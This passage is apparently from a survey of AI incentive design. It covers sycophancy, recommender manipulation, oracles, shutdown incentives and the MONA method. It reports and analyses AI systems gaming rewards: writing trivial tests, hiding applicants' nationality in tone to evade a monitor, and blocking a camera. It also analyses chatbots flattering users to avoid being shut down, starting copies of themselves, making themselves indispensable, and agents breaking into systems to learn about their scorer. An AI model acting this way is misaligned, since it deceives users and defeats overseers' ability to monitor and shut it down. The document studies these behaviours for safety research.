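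The assumption most worth challenging is that training depends only on the system's behaviour. Two systems that give the same answers in training may differ internally, so developers who could inspect internal states might be able to tell an honest system from a simulator. Friedl and colleagues suggest research on using such inspection to give feedback.

One approach is to train a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, asked a small language model whether 1,200 conclusions followed from their premises. Half did, but the model answered "yes" every time. A probe separated the valid conclusions from the invalid ones with a score of 0.96, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The model's output probabilities scored 0.89 on the same task, and shifting the threshold between "yes"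 and "no" raised its accuracy from 50% to 81%. The model's internal activity contained the information, and a bias towards "yes" was the main reason its answers didn't reflect it. A gap between a model's internal information and its answers is therefore weak evidence that it is simulating an evaluator.

A probe can also pick up the wrong variable. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested ways to get correct answers out of models using either no labels or labels only for an easier task. Some methods used probes and others used only prompts. In one test, each maths problem had a correct and an incorrect solution, and the prompt mentioned a character who agreed with one of them, chosen at random. This made the methods less accurate. On statements from a fact-checking website, most methods detected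 political leaning better than truth, even when the prompt asked about truth. Combining methods helped only partially. So a developer who looks inside a system for its beliefs may find its representation of someone else's opinion.

Results can look much better on data without such distractions. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025), researchers trained models on labels the models had produced themselves, chosen to be consistent with one another. On school maths problems and questions about common misconceptions, this worked as well as training on the true labels. Because no evaluator supplied the feedback, it could not contain an evaluator's mistakes, but it could still contain the model's own most prominent wrong idea.

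Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, keep the imperfect feedback and tell the system how reliable that feedback is. In their test, a model had to say whether a user's answer to a simple addition problem was right. Rejecting a wrong answer earned 1 point, and accepting it earned s points, where s ranged from 0.5 to 1.5 and stood for how easily the user's claims swayed the evaluator. Models trained without accurate information about s accepted about 48% of wrong answers. Models trained with a label giving s, and then told that the evaluator couldn't be swayed, accepted 21.6% on average. But the models from three of the nine training runs stayed sycophantic.

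This method tries to use simulation, since a system that simulates whichever evaluator the label describes should tell the truth when the label describes a perfect one. But the arithmetic test is much easier than the code problem, because the researchers knew the right answers and rejecting a wrong answer already scored highest whenever s was below 1. If no one can grade the difficult cases, developers can't check whether the method worked on them. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) makes the same point about any attempt to train on easy tasks and rely on the results generalizing to hard ones.

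### Flattery and persuasion

Sycophancy is the tendency of a language model to agree with or flatter its users when it should correct them. A sycophantic model resembles an evaluation simulator whose evaluator is the user, and users often state the verdict they prefer in their question.

Suppose a depositor who thinks her bank is sound asks a chatbot whether it is, and gives a thumbs up to any answer that agrees with her. The chatbot's best policy is to infer her opinion from the question and repeat it. Her opinion has a response incentive, and the evidence about the bank has none unless it influenced her opinion. If the bank fails, she may lose money because she relied on the answer, even though the chatbot did not affect the bank or change her opinion. As with the grade predictor's response to race, the harm comes from responding to a variable that should not matter.

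A manipulative chatbot would change what she thinks or does to get a better rating, as Williams and colleagues' models did when they left out the dangers of a harmful choice. Her opinion after reading the answer would then have a control incentive. But influencing an opinion isn't always worse than following it, since a chatbot that convinces her, correctly, that the bank is in trouble has helped her.

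A system can also change people by flattering them, even if it has no incentive to change them. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) cites research finding that conversations with sycophantic models made people's attitudes more extreme and increased their overconfidence. These changes are side effects of following the user's opinion if the ratings don't depend on them.

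A system should sometimes respond to a user's opinion. For example, a model that recommends films should respond to the user's taste. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) therefore count agreement as sycophantic only if the situation called for correction, qualification or resistance.

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later because it was too sycophantic. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI's later *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explained that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The model did well in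 offline evaluations, and the users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update anyway.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the model "so clearly has different goals than they want for it". OpenAI's explanation is closer to the case of an evaluator with predictable mistakes than to goal misgeneralisation, which Adler's remark might suggest. If users tend to reward agreement, a model that learns to agree has done what its score rewarded. The users in the trial couldn't expose the problem by rating the model, because their approval had helped cause it.

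OpenAI's description of the update includes both validating users' doubts and fuelling their anger. The model only has to detect a doubt to validate it, but fuelling anger changes the user. It is unclear whether the model made people angrier because angry users gave better ratings or as a side effect of agreeing with people who were already angry. To find out, researchers could test whether the model behaves the same way with simulated users whose feelings never change.

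### Measuring sycophancy and finding its source

The usual tests of sycophancy measure a model's responses but give it no chance to steer the user. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models the same 3,298 messages, each written in the voice of a particular fictional user to invite agreement, and scored one reply to each. No user reacted to the replies, so the models had nothing to gain by influencing anyone. Adding a paragraph that described the fictional user raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by an average of 7 percentage points, while describing a different user made little difference.

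The researchers changed the description and kept the message fixed, which is close to the intervention in the definition of a response. All 14 models became more sycophantic, by between 0.3 points (Claude 4.6 Opus) and 21.4 points (GPT-4o mini). The users were fictional, so the figures don't measure how often this happens in ordinary use.

Other tests are harder to interpret. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites a finding by Laban and colleagues that asking "are you sure?" made ten models change 46% of their answers on average. The question gives no reason to prefer another answer, so the models were responding to the user's doubt. But a model that has made a mistake ought to reconsider, so to measure sycophancy we also need to know how often the model abandons a correct answer.

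Bhattacharjee and colleagues found only a weak preference for agreeable answers in three collections of human preferences, although a common explanation for models' agreeableness is that they learn it from people's ratings. In the collection with the strongest preference, the chosen answer was more agreeable 35.5% of the time and less agreeable 24.9% of the time. Much of the preference came from cases where agreement was appropriate. When a user made an invalid moral claim, voters on Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing models, clearly favoured agreement, whereas raters in a five-country study of values slightly favoured disagreement. Whether the evaluator makes mistakes that a model can learn therefore depends partly on whom the developers ask.

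AI evaluators can have the same fault. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked a language model to write marking guidelines for values such as supportiveness and social harmony. The guideline for social harmony rewarded avoiding "contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". They then trained a small model on 20 guidelines of this kind and on 20 that emphasised the opposite values. Inappropriate agreement averaged 39.9% after training on the first set and 36.9% after training on the second. The difference is modest, and the researchers had picked these values because they were likely to produce it. For 20 values picked at random, the difference was positive for some and negative for others.

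Ratings may not be the main source of sycophancy. Yang and colleagues measured sycophancy in three ways in three open models at each stage of training. After supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example answers, every model was already at least 92% as sycophantic as it would be after preference training. Preference training increased sycophancy in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

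Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, studied 13 versions of models from five families. Models trained only to predict text rarely dropped an answer when a user objected, whereas every version with further training did so. Yang and colleagues found high rates of the same behaviour even in models trained only to predict text. Such models aren't built for conversation, so it is hard to measure how they respond to objections. Both studies found sycophancy in models trained on example answers but not yet on preferences.

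A system can have a response incentive on the user's opinion even if nobody rewards it for approval. A model trained to predict text or copy example answers scores well by matching what the writer wrote. If replies in the training data tend to agree with the person they address, that person's opinion helps to predict the reply, and the best policy uses it. Removing the thumbs up from the score would leave this incentive in place. Yang and colleagues recommend that developers address sycophancy starting when they choose the data for pre-training and fine-tuning.

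## Objectives that keep the response and remove the control incentive

Designers want a recommender to respond to its users' opinions but not to gain anything by changing them. Similarly, they want an assistant to shut down when its user asks but not to gain anything by stopping the user from asking.

No variable can have both a response incentive and a control incentive at the same decision, so the design aim concerns a variable at two different times or at two different decisions. The recommender should have a response incentive on the opinions a user holds before seeing the posts, and no control incentive on the user's opinions afterwards. A shutdown instruction comes between two decisions, and the system should have no control incentive on it at the earlier decision and should respond to it at the later one.

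### Predicted clicks

Everitt and colleagues' recommender earns a point for each click, so its diagram has a path from the posts through the user's influenced opinions to the score. They propose scoring it instead on the clicks predicted by a separately trained model of the user's original opinions. The posts still influence the user, but no path now leads from the influenced opinions to the score, so the recommender has no control incentive on those opinions.

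The path from the original opinions through the model to the choice of posts remains, so a football fan still gets football posts. The recommender has a control incentive on predicted clicks, so it still chooses posts that its users are likely to enjoy.

The ideal prediction is the number of clicks a post would get if the user's opinions were what they would have been after inert posts, which change nobody's mind. In the earlier example with a moderate user, a news post is inert and an outrage post makes the user extreme. The table compares the two scoring methods for three versions of the outrage post, including the one that gets 7 clicks whatever the user's opinions are.

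| Outrage post | Actual clicks (outrage / news) | Clicks if opinions stayed moderate (outrage / news) | Best post for actual clicks | Best post for hypothetical clicks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly dull | 7 / 5 | 4 / 5 | outrage | news |
| Very dull | 4 / 5 | 1 / 5 | news | news |
| Popular with everyone | 7 / 5 | 7 / 5 | outrage | outrage |

The new score changes the recommender's choice only when the outrage post is slightly dull, because in that case the original recommender chose the post for its effect of making the user extreme. When the post is popular with everyone, the redesigned recommender still shows it and the user still becomes extreme.

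Developers can't get hypothetical clicks from their records. In this example, everyone who has read the outrage post has extreme opinions, so the records don't include a moderate user's clicks on it. If the developers train the click model on pairs of posts and clicks, it will learn that the outrage post gets 7 clicks and the news post gets 5. The redesigned recommender will then show the outrage post, as the original one did. Its diagram has no path from the influenced opinions to the score, but the click model already includes the effect of those opinions.

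Everitt and colleagues warn about this and suggest training the model to predict the clicks each post would get if the user saw it on its own. That works if opinions shift slowly over many posts, because a single post then has little effect on the user before they click. It doesn't work in our example, where one post can change the user.

If some readers of the outrage post stayed moderate, developers could count their clicks instead. But readers the post doesn't persuade may differ in other ways from those it does, and they may simply like it less.

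Carroll and colleagues get further by assuming they know the rule that connects a user's current preferences to the user's choice from a list. Under this rule, the probability of choosing an item rises exponentially with how engaging the user finds it. Records of what users saw and chose therefore contain information about their preferences at each moment, and a model trained on these records can estimate how preferences would develop under a different recommender. The records should come from many recommenders, because otherwise the model has to extrapolate to lists that users have never seen.

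The researchers trained their model on the histories of 7,500 simulated users, with ten choices each. The model estimated preferences almost as well as a calculation that used the true rules for how the users changed, even when the researchers gave it a somewhat wrong choice rule. They then used the model to train new recommenders and to score them. The score was the sum of the three engagement measures from their comparison of short-sighted and long-term recommenders.

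| Recommender trained on the model's simulated users | Model's estimate of the total score | True total score |
|---|---|---|
| Long-term, no penalty | 7.17 | 3.36 |
| Long-term, with a penalty for shifting preferences | 15.15 | 15.52 |

The model ranked the two recommenders correctly, but it gave the one that shifted preferences more than twice the score it deserved. Developers who used such a model to decide whether a recommender was acceptable, and not just which of two was better, could approve one they should reject. With real users, they could check the model's predictions of choices, but nobody could check its estimates of preferences.

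### Path-specific objectives

The same idea works for variables other than opinions. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) divides a system's environment into an ordinary part and a "delicate" part. A variable is delicate if it is hard to say what value it should have and if deliberate influence on it can easily do harm. Political beliefs are one example. Asset prices are another, since the law may forbid moving them on purpose.

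Let Z be the delicate part, a the action under consideration, ā a default action and π the policy that the system will follow afterwards. The path-specific objective scores a by

U_{π, Z_ā, a}(ε),

which is the total reward in case ε if the system takes action a and then follows π, but Z takes the values it would have had after ā. The action gets credit for its effects along every path except those that pass through Z.

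To train a system this way, developers simulate the default action and record Z's values. They then simulate the action under consideration, replace Z with the recorded value at each step, and train on the resulting reward. The recorded values don't depend on the action, so the system can't raise its score by influencing Z. If developers can't simulate a default policy, they can use a rule for how Z usually changes or hold Z at its current value.

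In a small test, a robot has to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns 1 point because the ice cream has partly melted. The short way earns 10, but a person is standing in it. An ordinary agent pushes the person into a river and takes the short way. The path-specific objective holds the person's position fixed, so pushing gains nothing and the robot goes the long way. If the person is already in the river, the position is fixed there, and the robot takes the short way. The robot responds to where the person is but has no reason to push them into the river or help them out of it.

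The researchers also had the robot act at random 10% of the time, so it sometimes pushed the person by accident and then took the short way. On a measure that subtracts 11 points for each push, this robot scored 0.9 on average. The robot that never acted at random scored 1, and the ordinary agent scored −1.

A second test used Krueger and colleagues' simulated news service, with ten types of user and ten types of article. The researchers treated users' interests as delicate but left the recommender free to increase their loyalty. When choosing which learners to copy, they calculated each learner's score as if interests had not responded to its recommendations. Across 100 runs, all three ways of setting the default reduced the drift in users' interests with little loss of accuracy, and added less than 15% to the training time.

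Krueger and colleagues had tried to remove the same incentive by rotating learners between copies of the environment, with disappointing results. Farquhar and colleagues explain that rotation weakened the incentive but didn't remove it, because each learner returned to the same copy after a fixed number of steps. In their own runs, rotation at first slowed learning and reduced the drift in users' interests. Later it made the recommenders more accurate, and users' interests drifted further than with no intervention.

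Interests drifted even when the recommendations were random, because the simulation makes users more interested in whatever they see. An accurate recommender shows each user the same topics repeatedly, so it causes drift whether or not it has a control incentive. The method is therefore safe only if Z is what the researchers call stable, meaning that influence without a motive is unlikely to do harm. They compare it with software that makes users type the name of a file collection before deleting it, which prevents accidental deletion but not deliberate deletion. Removing a control incentive has the opposite limitation, since it protects against deliberate influence but not accidental influence.

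They suggest that political preferences may be fairly stable, since people already live among influences that pull in many directions. This seems optimistic for a recommender that shows each user the same kind of post every day. They acknowledge that the posts that interest a user most might also be the ones that would radicalise them. The outrage post that is popular with everyone is an example. The method could still help researchers measure the problem, because any change in opinion that remains after removing the control incentive must be a side effect.

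Path-specific objectives are also hard to measure, especially over several steps. Suppose a post makes a user stay longer, and a longer stay both earns advertising revenue and shifts the user's opinions. The objective should count the effect on revenue but ignore the effect on opinions. Calculating it requires a case in which revenue responds to a long stay while the same user's opinions respond to a short one. No experiment can produce this case, so developers must either assume how the two effects combine or use a simulation in which they know.

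### Scoring only the forecasts that nobody reads

For the bank forecaster, a path-specific objective would compare each forecast with what would have happened to the bank if depositors had not read it. Developers can't observe that outcome after publishing a forecast, but they can if they occasionally withhold one.

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, propose such an objective for oracles, which are AI systems that can act only by answering questions. With a small probability, the system's answer goes to an automatic scorer and nobody reads it. Otherwise people read the answer, and the system gets a reward of zero whatever happens next. The reward is I_E × S, where S is the usual score and I_E is 1 if the answer is withheld (event E) and 0 otherwise.

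Suppose developers withhold one forecast in twenty, chosen at random after the forecaster has answered, and score only the withheld forecasts. Depositors have nothing to react to on those days, so each policy is as accurate as it was when the forecast was sealed. D = G is therefore the best policy for every value of q, the probability that a false alarm brings down a sound bank. At q = 0.98, this policy leads to runs in 36.9% of cases when the forecast is published, compared with 98.6% under the policy that ordinary scoring would reward.

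The method also fixes the opposite failure, in which the forecaster scored best by saying "no run" every day because rescues turned its correct warnings into errors. If only withheld forecasts are scored, a warning that leads to a rescue does not lower the forecaster's score, so it goes back to repeating the indicator.

The answers predict what would happen if nobody read them, so they may be wrong once somebody does. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. Publishing a prediction changed the company's profit to 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the prediction. If a company would have made 6, the network learned to predict 6, and the company made 7.8 after publication. The network's error fell to zero for withheld predictions but not for published ones. A published prediction of 10.5 would have come true, but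 only because it raised the profit to that level.

A forecaster with no reason to cause runs still causes some through its false alarms. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) lists such effects among the basic problems with relying on AI oracles and points out that a system unaware of its situation could still produce a self-fulfilling prophecy.

Withholding answers slows learning because the system learns only from the answers nobody uses. If one forecast in twenty is withheld, the system needs twenty days to get the feedback it would otherwise get in one. The event being forecast must also still happen. If doctors ask whether a treatment works and the answer is withheld, someone has to try the treatment anyway so that the answer can be scored. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a version that withholds answers only inside the model the system uses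 for planning. Every real answer can then be used, but the forecasts are only as good as the model's predictions of what happens when nobody reads them.

The control incentive returns if a published answer can affect a later score. Suppose the forecaster first forecasts whether a large bank will fail, and later does the same for several small banks that would all fail if the large one did. Nobody reacts to forecasts about the small banks. On each small bank whose forecast is withheld, the forecaster scores 0.9 if the large bank survives and 1 if the large bank fails.

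When the indicator for the large bank reads 0, forecasting "run" lowers the expected score for that bank by 0.91 if the forecast is withheld. If the forecast is published and q is 0.98, the false alarm almost always brings the bank down, which makes the small banks perfectly predictable. Allowing for the 5% chance that it is withheld, the false alarm raises the expected score on each small bank by about 0.09. If training adds up all these scores, a false alarm raises the total once there are 11 small banks. Armstrong and O'Rourke avoid this by ending the system's run after each answer, before anyone reads it, so that no later reward can depend on what readers do.

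A second forecaster can also undo the design. Suppose that whenever developers withhold a forecast, they ask an identical forecaster the same question and publish its answer. The withheld forecast is then scored in a world where depositors have read a forecast produced by the same policy. With q at 0.98, always forecasting "run" is again the best policy, as it was when the original forecast was public. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore say that nobody should ask another oracle the same question after an answer has been withheld.

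They also consider limiting an oracle to a short list of answers that are safe to read. This makes it hard for the system to persuade people to give it more power, but it doesn't solve the forecaster's problem, because the forecaster has only two possible answers and one of them can start a bank run.

### Shutdown instructions

Everitt and colleagues suggest giving a system a response incentive for shutdown requests, but a system that does the opposite of every request is also responding to it. A system that would obey a request might still try to prevent the user from making one.

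Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, study a chatbot trained to keep its user talking. Its early decision shapes the conversation, and so influences whether the user asks it to stop. Later, the chatbot decides whether to obey. It might disobey by opening a new window and continuing the conversation. Let H be the user's request, where H = 0 means "shut down", and let S = 0 mean that the system has shut down. Let U be the value of the outcome to the user, where 0 is neutral. They show that the outcome for the user is neutral or better on average if three conditions hold.

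1. Obedience: the system always shuts down if the user asks, so P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1. Because this is an intervention, it covers occasions on which the user would not normally have asked. Shutting down includes stopping any copies or other programs the system has started.
2. Vigilance: the user asks for a shutdown whenever, given what the user knows, shutting down has a higher expected value than continuing.
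3. Caution: shutting the system down would not harm the user on average, so E[U_{S=0}] ≥ 0.

The proof considers each situation in which the user might request a shutdown. If shutting down is better than continuing, a vigilant user asks for it and an obedient system complies. Otherwise, the user is no worse off if the system continues. On average, the user therefore does at least as well as if the system had always shut down, and caution means that always shutting down would have been no worse than neutral.

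A system that isn't cautious can make itself indispensable. Suppose an assistant reorganises a company's records so that only it can read them. Keeping it running costs the company 4, and shutting it down would cost 10. The managers are vigilant and the assistant is obedient, but the managers never ask it to shut down because that would cost more, and they are worse off than if they had never used it.

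Obedience and vigilance matter even when a system gets the right result without them. One of Carey and Everitt's chatbots manipulates its user into giving the wrong instruction, works out what the user really prefers, and does the opposite of the instruction, so it still shuts down whenever it should. But if the user came to care only about being obeyed, this chatbot would do harm, while one that followed instructions without manipulating the user would not.

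Suppose the chatbot gets a reward of 10 if the conversation continues and 0 if the user asks to end it, which has a 40% chance of happening. Flattering the user lowers that chance to 10% but reduces the reward by 1. The expected reward is 6 if the chatbot is honest and 8 if it flatters, so the user's request has a control incentive when the chatbot decides whether to flatter. A method called utility indifference gives a chatbot that shuts down on request the reward it would have expected if the user had not asked. The expected reward is then 10 for honesty and 9 for flattery, so the chatbot no longer gains by flattering.

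Now suppose the chatbot could earn 2 more by starting a copy of itself that would keep running after a shutdown. Developers impose a penalty of 5 if anything is still running after a request. Under utility indifference, the compensation also offsets the penalty, so the chatbot expects 12 if it starts a copy and 10 if it doesn't. Causal indifference avoids this by adding the chatbot's score when developers set the request to "continue" to its score when they set it to "shut down". Starting a copy then gives 12 − 5 = 7, while not starting one gives 10. The chatbot can't raise its score by influencing the request, which is fixed in each case, but it can lose points by being unprepared for it. Causal indifference is a path-specific objective that ignores the path from the early decision to the request.

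This removes the control incentive and keeps the response, but it does not ensure vigilance. A chatbot that notices it has been giving dangerous advice gains nothing by hiding this from the user or by reporting it. If reporting lowers its reward at all, its best policy is to keep quiet. Designers who want the user to be well informed need the system to influence the user's request by telling the truth, but cutting every path to the request also removes any reward for doing so.

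Another approach is to make the system learn what the user prefers and pursue it. Such a system has a response incentive on the instruction as long as the instruction is useful evidence of the user's preferences. If the system starts with wrong assumptions about the user, or thinks the user often makes mistakes, it may treat "stop" as weak evidence and carry on, even though this is the signal designers most want it to follow. The bank forecaster ignores an unreliable indicator for the same reason.

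Carey and Everitt propose choosing the policy with the highest score among those that meet all three conditions. But vigilance and caution depend on what is good for the user, and someone who could write that down in full could train the system to pursue it. Carey and Everitt suggest approximations, such as having AI advisers debate a plan in front of the user, or penalising actions with large or irreversible effects. The conditions also allow manipulation unrelated to shutdown. For example, a system that cured cancer while manipulating its user into giving it more computing power could satisfy all three.

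### Rewarding one step at a time

Reinforcement learning trains a system by rewarding its actions. On tasks with several steps, it normally gives an early action credit for rewards that come later, so the early action has a control incentive on the later states and rewards. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, remove this credit. MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary training scores an action by its immediate reward plus the expected sum of later rewards. MONA scores it by

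r^I + r^A,

where r^I is the immediate reward and r^A is an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later. The control test shows that each action has a control incentive on its own state, reward and approval, but none on anything that comes after. The recommender that is rewarded for predicted clicks is a special case, with the prediction as the approval and no other reward.

Two of their experiments used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model. In the first, the model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. A second model rewarded it for valid, correct tests, but not for covering the whole problem. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but very simple tests, which made the second step easy. Its measured reward was high, but its code did badly on a separate set of good tests. The model trained with MONA had a lower measured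 reward but wrote better code. Both training methods used the same reward at each step, so the difference came from whether the first step got credit for the second. The researchers had told the model to be a bad programmer to leave it room to improve, so the size of the difference may not carry over to normal training.

In the second experiment, the model rewrote a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the rewritten version. In the artificial data, nationality predicted the right decision every time, and the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. With ordinary training, the model learned to describe the same finances more favourably for applicants of some nationalities than for others, and its decisions depended on the tone. Changing only the nationality in the application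 sharply reduced the model's performance. With MONA, the same change made almost no difference, and the decisions were about as accurate as they could be without knowing the nationality.

The design aim is the same as for the recommender. The second step should respond to the rewritten application, and the first step should have no incentive to plant anything in it for the second step.

A third experiment used a small grid on which an agent had to push one box into a hole while a camera watched. An agent trained on long-term reward learned to block the camera with a box and push both boxes in to score twice. The agent trained with MONA pushed in one box, as intended. When the researchers made the approval less accurate, the agent had to take more future steps into account to complete the task, but it could still complete it without blocking the camera.

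As with withheld forecasts, the design fails if the outcome affects the score. In the loan task, the researchers tried calculating the approval by giving the rewritten application to a fixed copy of the model and checking whether the copy's decision was right. The model quickly learned to encode nationality in a tone that the copy would pick up. The overseer must therefore judge whether an action looks useful without checking how it turned out. This limits what the system can learn, because a move like AlphaGo's Move 37, which baffled expert Go players until they saw how the game ended, would probably earn no approval.

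MONA still leaves the system a reason to mislead the overseer within a single step. For example, Farquhar and colleagues say it can't solve sycophancy, because a flattering answer earns its reward immediately. They thought MONA was probably unnecessary for the systems of early 2025. In July 2026, agents broke into another company's systems to learn about their own scorer, which is a reason to reconsider that view.

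A system may still carry out a plan after the reward for it is removed, because it may have learned the behaviour elsewhere. In one run of the loan experiment, the researchers accidentally rewarded the model for mentioning nationality when they had meant to penalise it. The model still left nationality out of its summaries and encoded it in their tone. The researchers think the model was disposed not to mention nationality before this training, and that this influenced which strategies it tried.

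## Whether tracking the world makes a system world-directed, and what follows for tool AI

A forecaster that earns points only for forecasts nobody reads has no reason to start a bank run. But its score still depends on what happens to banks, so it is tempting to say that it has a goal about the world. An objective can be directed at a variable in the world in at least four senses:

1. The score depends on the variable, so for at least one output, a change in the variable would change the score.
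2. The best output depends on the variable, which is a response incentive.
3. The system would score higher if it could set the variable, which is value of control.
4. The system's output affects the variable, and that effect changes the score, which is a control incentive.

The table applies all four to each of five systems. For the published forecaster, half of all false alarms bring down the bank (q = 0.5). The thermostat is the heater controller described earlier, in a room that may start the hour at 18, 19 or 21 degrees.

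| System | Variable | Score depends on it | Response incentive | Value of control | Control incentive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculator | Sum typed in | yes | yes | no | no |
| Sealed forecaster | Bank's condition | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Sealed forecaster | Outcome | yes | no | yes | no |
| Published forecaster | Bank's condition | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Published forecaster | Outcome | yes | no | yes | yes |
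| Recommender | Opinions before the posts | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Recommender | Opinions after the posts | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Thermostat | Temperature now | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Thermostat | Temperature in an hour | yes | no | yes | yes |

The score depends on the variable in every row, so this sense of "world-directed" does not distinguish a calculator from a recommender. Every system also has a response incentive on something.

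The calculator lacks value of control because it gets every sum right, so its score doesn't depend on which sums people type. A calculator that made mistakes on long sums would score higher if people typed short ones, but it couldn't bring this about, because its display doesn't affect what they type. A chatbot's answers do affect what people ask next. Suppose a chatbot is right on 95% of easy questions and 60% of hard ones, and it gets one point for each correct answer in the conversation. If a correct but dull first answer makes the user's next question easy instead of hard, it raises the expected score by 0.35. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* lists among the problems with AI oracles that their responses might manipulate users into asking easy questions.

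### Two ways to make a forecast match

The bank forecaster scores 1 if its forecast matches the outcome. The formula doesn't specify the direction of fit, philosophers' term for which of the two should change if they differ. If a building differs from its map, someone should correct the map, but if it differs from its blueprint, someone should correct the building.

The diagram shows the direction that the formula leaves out. While the forecast is sealed, only the forecast can change to match the outcome, but once depositors read it, the outcome can also change to match the forecast. Some everyday documents work in both directions, such as a railway timetable, which passengers use to find out when trains leave and drivers use to decide when to leave. Similarly, depositors who read "run" and withdraw their money treat the forecast as news about the bank and also help make it true.

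There is a good argument for calling an accuracy objective world-directed even when forecasts stay sealed, because developers can start publishing the forecasts without changing the objective. Under the sealed version, the outcome has a value of control of 0.1, and influence over the outcome could add no more than that because the score can't exceed 1. When q is 0.98, publication lets the forecaster gain 0.086 of that 0.1 by always forecasting a run. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* makes the same point about oracles in general, that changing the world can make questions about it easier to answer.

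The argument against calling a system world-directed because it tracks the world is that value of control doesn't give the system a reason to do anything. A lottery ticket holder would gain from setting the winning numbers, but that doesn't affect which ticket to buy. And if depending on the world were enough to make an objective world-directed, every working instrument would qualify, including a smoke detector, because it responds to what it measures.

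Both arguments are sound, but they answer different questions. Of the four, only a control incentive can make a system's best output depend on changing something. Someone deciding whether a forecaster is safe to run today needs to know its control incentives, and also its value of control if they want to know whether it will stay safe when people start using it differently.

### Systems that would adapt to their own influence

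Another way to ask whether a system aims at the world is to ask whether it is an agent. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) count a system as an agent if it would choose a different policy if its actions had different effects. In their example, a firm that sets a price to maximise profit would change that price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to prices. They contrast this with a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe, which would not change if the pipe were wider.

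Their worked example is a mouse in the middle of three squares that chooses to go left or right. The floor is icy, so it slides the wrong way a quarter of the time. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. Going right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and going left gets it with probability 0.3. If the cheese were usually on the left, a mouse that had learned this would go left. It would also go left if it had learned that the ice sent it the wrong way three times out of four, because choosing left would then usually take it right.

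An ordinary thermostat fails this test. If someone replaced the heater with a cooler, the thermostat would still turn it on when the room was cold. But its designers would have built a different thermostat if they had known about the cooler, so the thermostat together with its design process passes. Kenton and colleagues reach the same conclusion about most systems trained by reinforcement learning. The training process is an agent, but the finished policy generally isn't, because it no longer changes. They consider it an important insight that simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them.

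In the bank forecaster example, whether there is an agent depends on the training method. A finished forecaster that repeats its indicator will keep doing so whatever effect its public forecasts have. Developers who try out several forecasters and copy the most accurate one would end up with D = G if q were 0.5 and with the constant forecast "run" if q were 0.98. Their selection process adapts to how forecasts influence banks, so it is an agent under this definition. Retraining on past records keeps D = G for both values of q.

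In other cases, though, retraining can adapt to a forecast's influence without rewarding forecasts for their effects. Suppose a warning now prompts the central bank to rescue the bank 80% of the time. Under D = G, runs follow only 16% of readings of 1, so the retrained forecaster stops issuing warnings. The rescues then stop, runs follow 79% of readings of 1, and the next version issues warnings again. The policy changes because its influence has changed, so the one-line definition seems to count the retraining process as an agent. But this back-and-forth doesn't fit the idea Kenton and colleagues start from, that an agent acts because it expects its action to bring about an outcome it finds desirable.

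Agency in this sense is a response to the strength of an arrow in the diagram, not to a variable. The forecaster responds to the bank's condition whenever it uses its indicator, but to be an agent it would also have to respond to how strongly its own forecast affects the bank. A language model might do so without retraining if its instructions included a sentence saying that depositors now read its forecasts. One could test whether a deployed tool is an agent by changing only that sentence and comparing the forecasts.

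The control test can miss adaptation that happens in another part of a system, much as it did for the Q-learner scored on its own estimates. Everitt, Fox and colleagues give the example of an actor that chooses actions to get high ratings from a critic, while the critic learns to predict the actual reward. A diagram of only the actor's decision shows no control incentive on the state of the environment, but the actor behaves as if it were trying to control that state.

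### Karnofsky's tools

The term "tool AI" comes from Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, who introduced the idea in 2011. *Tools versus agents* quotes his definitions from a later critique of the Singularity Institute, an organisation that worked on the risks of advanced AI. Under these definitions, tools and agents both first calculate, from an existing data set, which action would maximise some quantity P. An agent then carries out the action, while a tool summarises the calculation for the user, including the action, its likely effects and other actions that would also do well. *Tools versus agents* gives the example of an AI that is asked to prevent human suffering and produces two plans, to kill all humans or to cure all diseases. The user of a tool can read the plans and reject the first.

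In the diagram, Karnofsky's tools and agents differ in how their output affects P. An agent's action affects P directly, while a tool's summary affects P only through what the user believes and does. If the developers score the tool on P, the user's choice lies on the path from the output to the score, so the diagram admits a control incentive on that choice. The user can still block a bad plan, but how reliably they do so depends on how well they resist a persuasive summary.

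Karnofsky's definition doesn't specify what score a tool should be trained on, and the control incentives depend on that. A navigation app similar to Google Maps, his favourite example, might recommend a route and estimate the journey time. Suppose the main road takes 20 minutes half the time and 40 the other half, the back road always takes 45, and drivers follow the recommendation.

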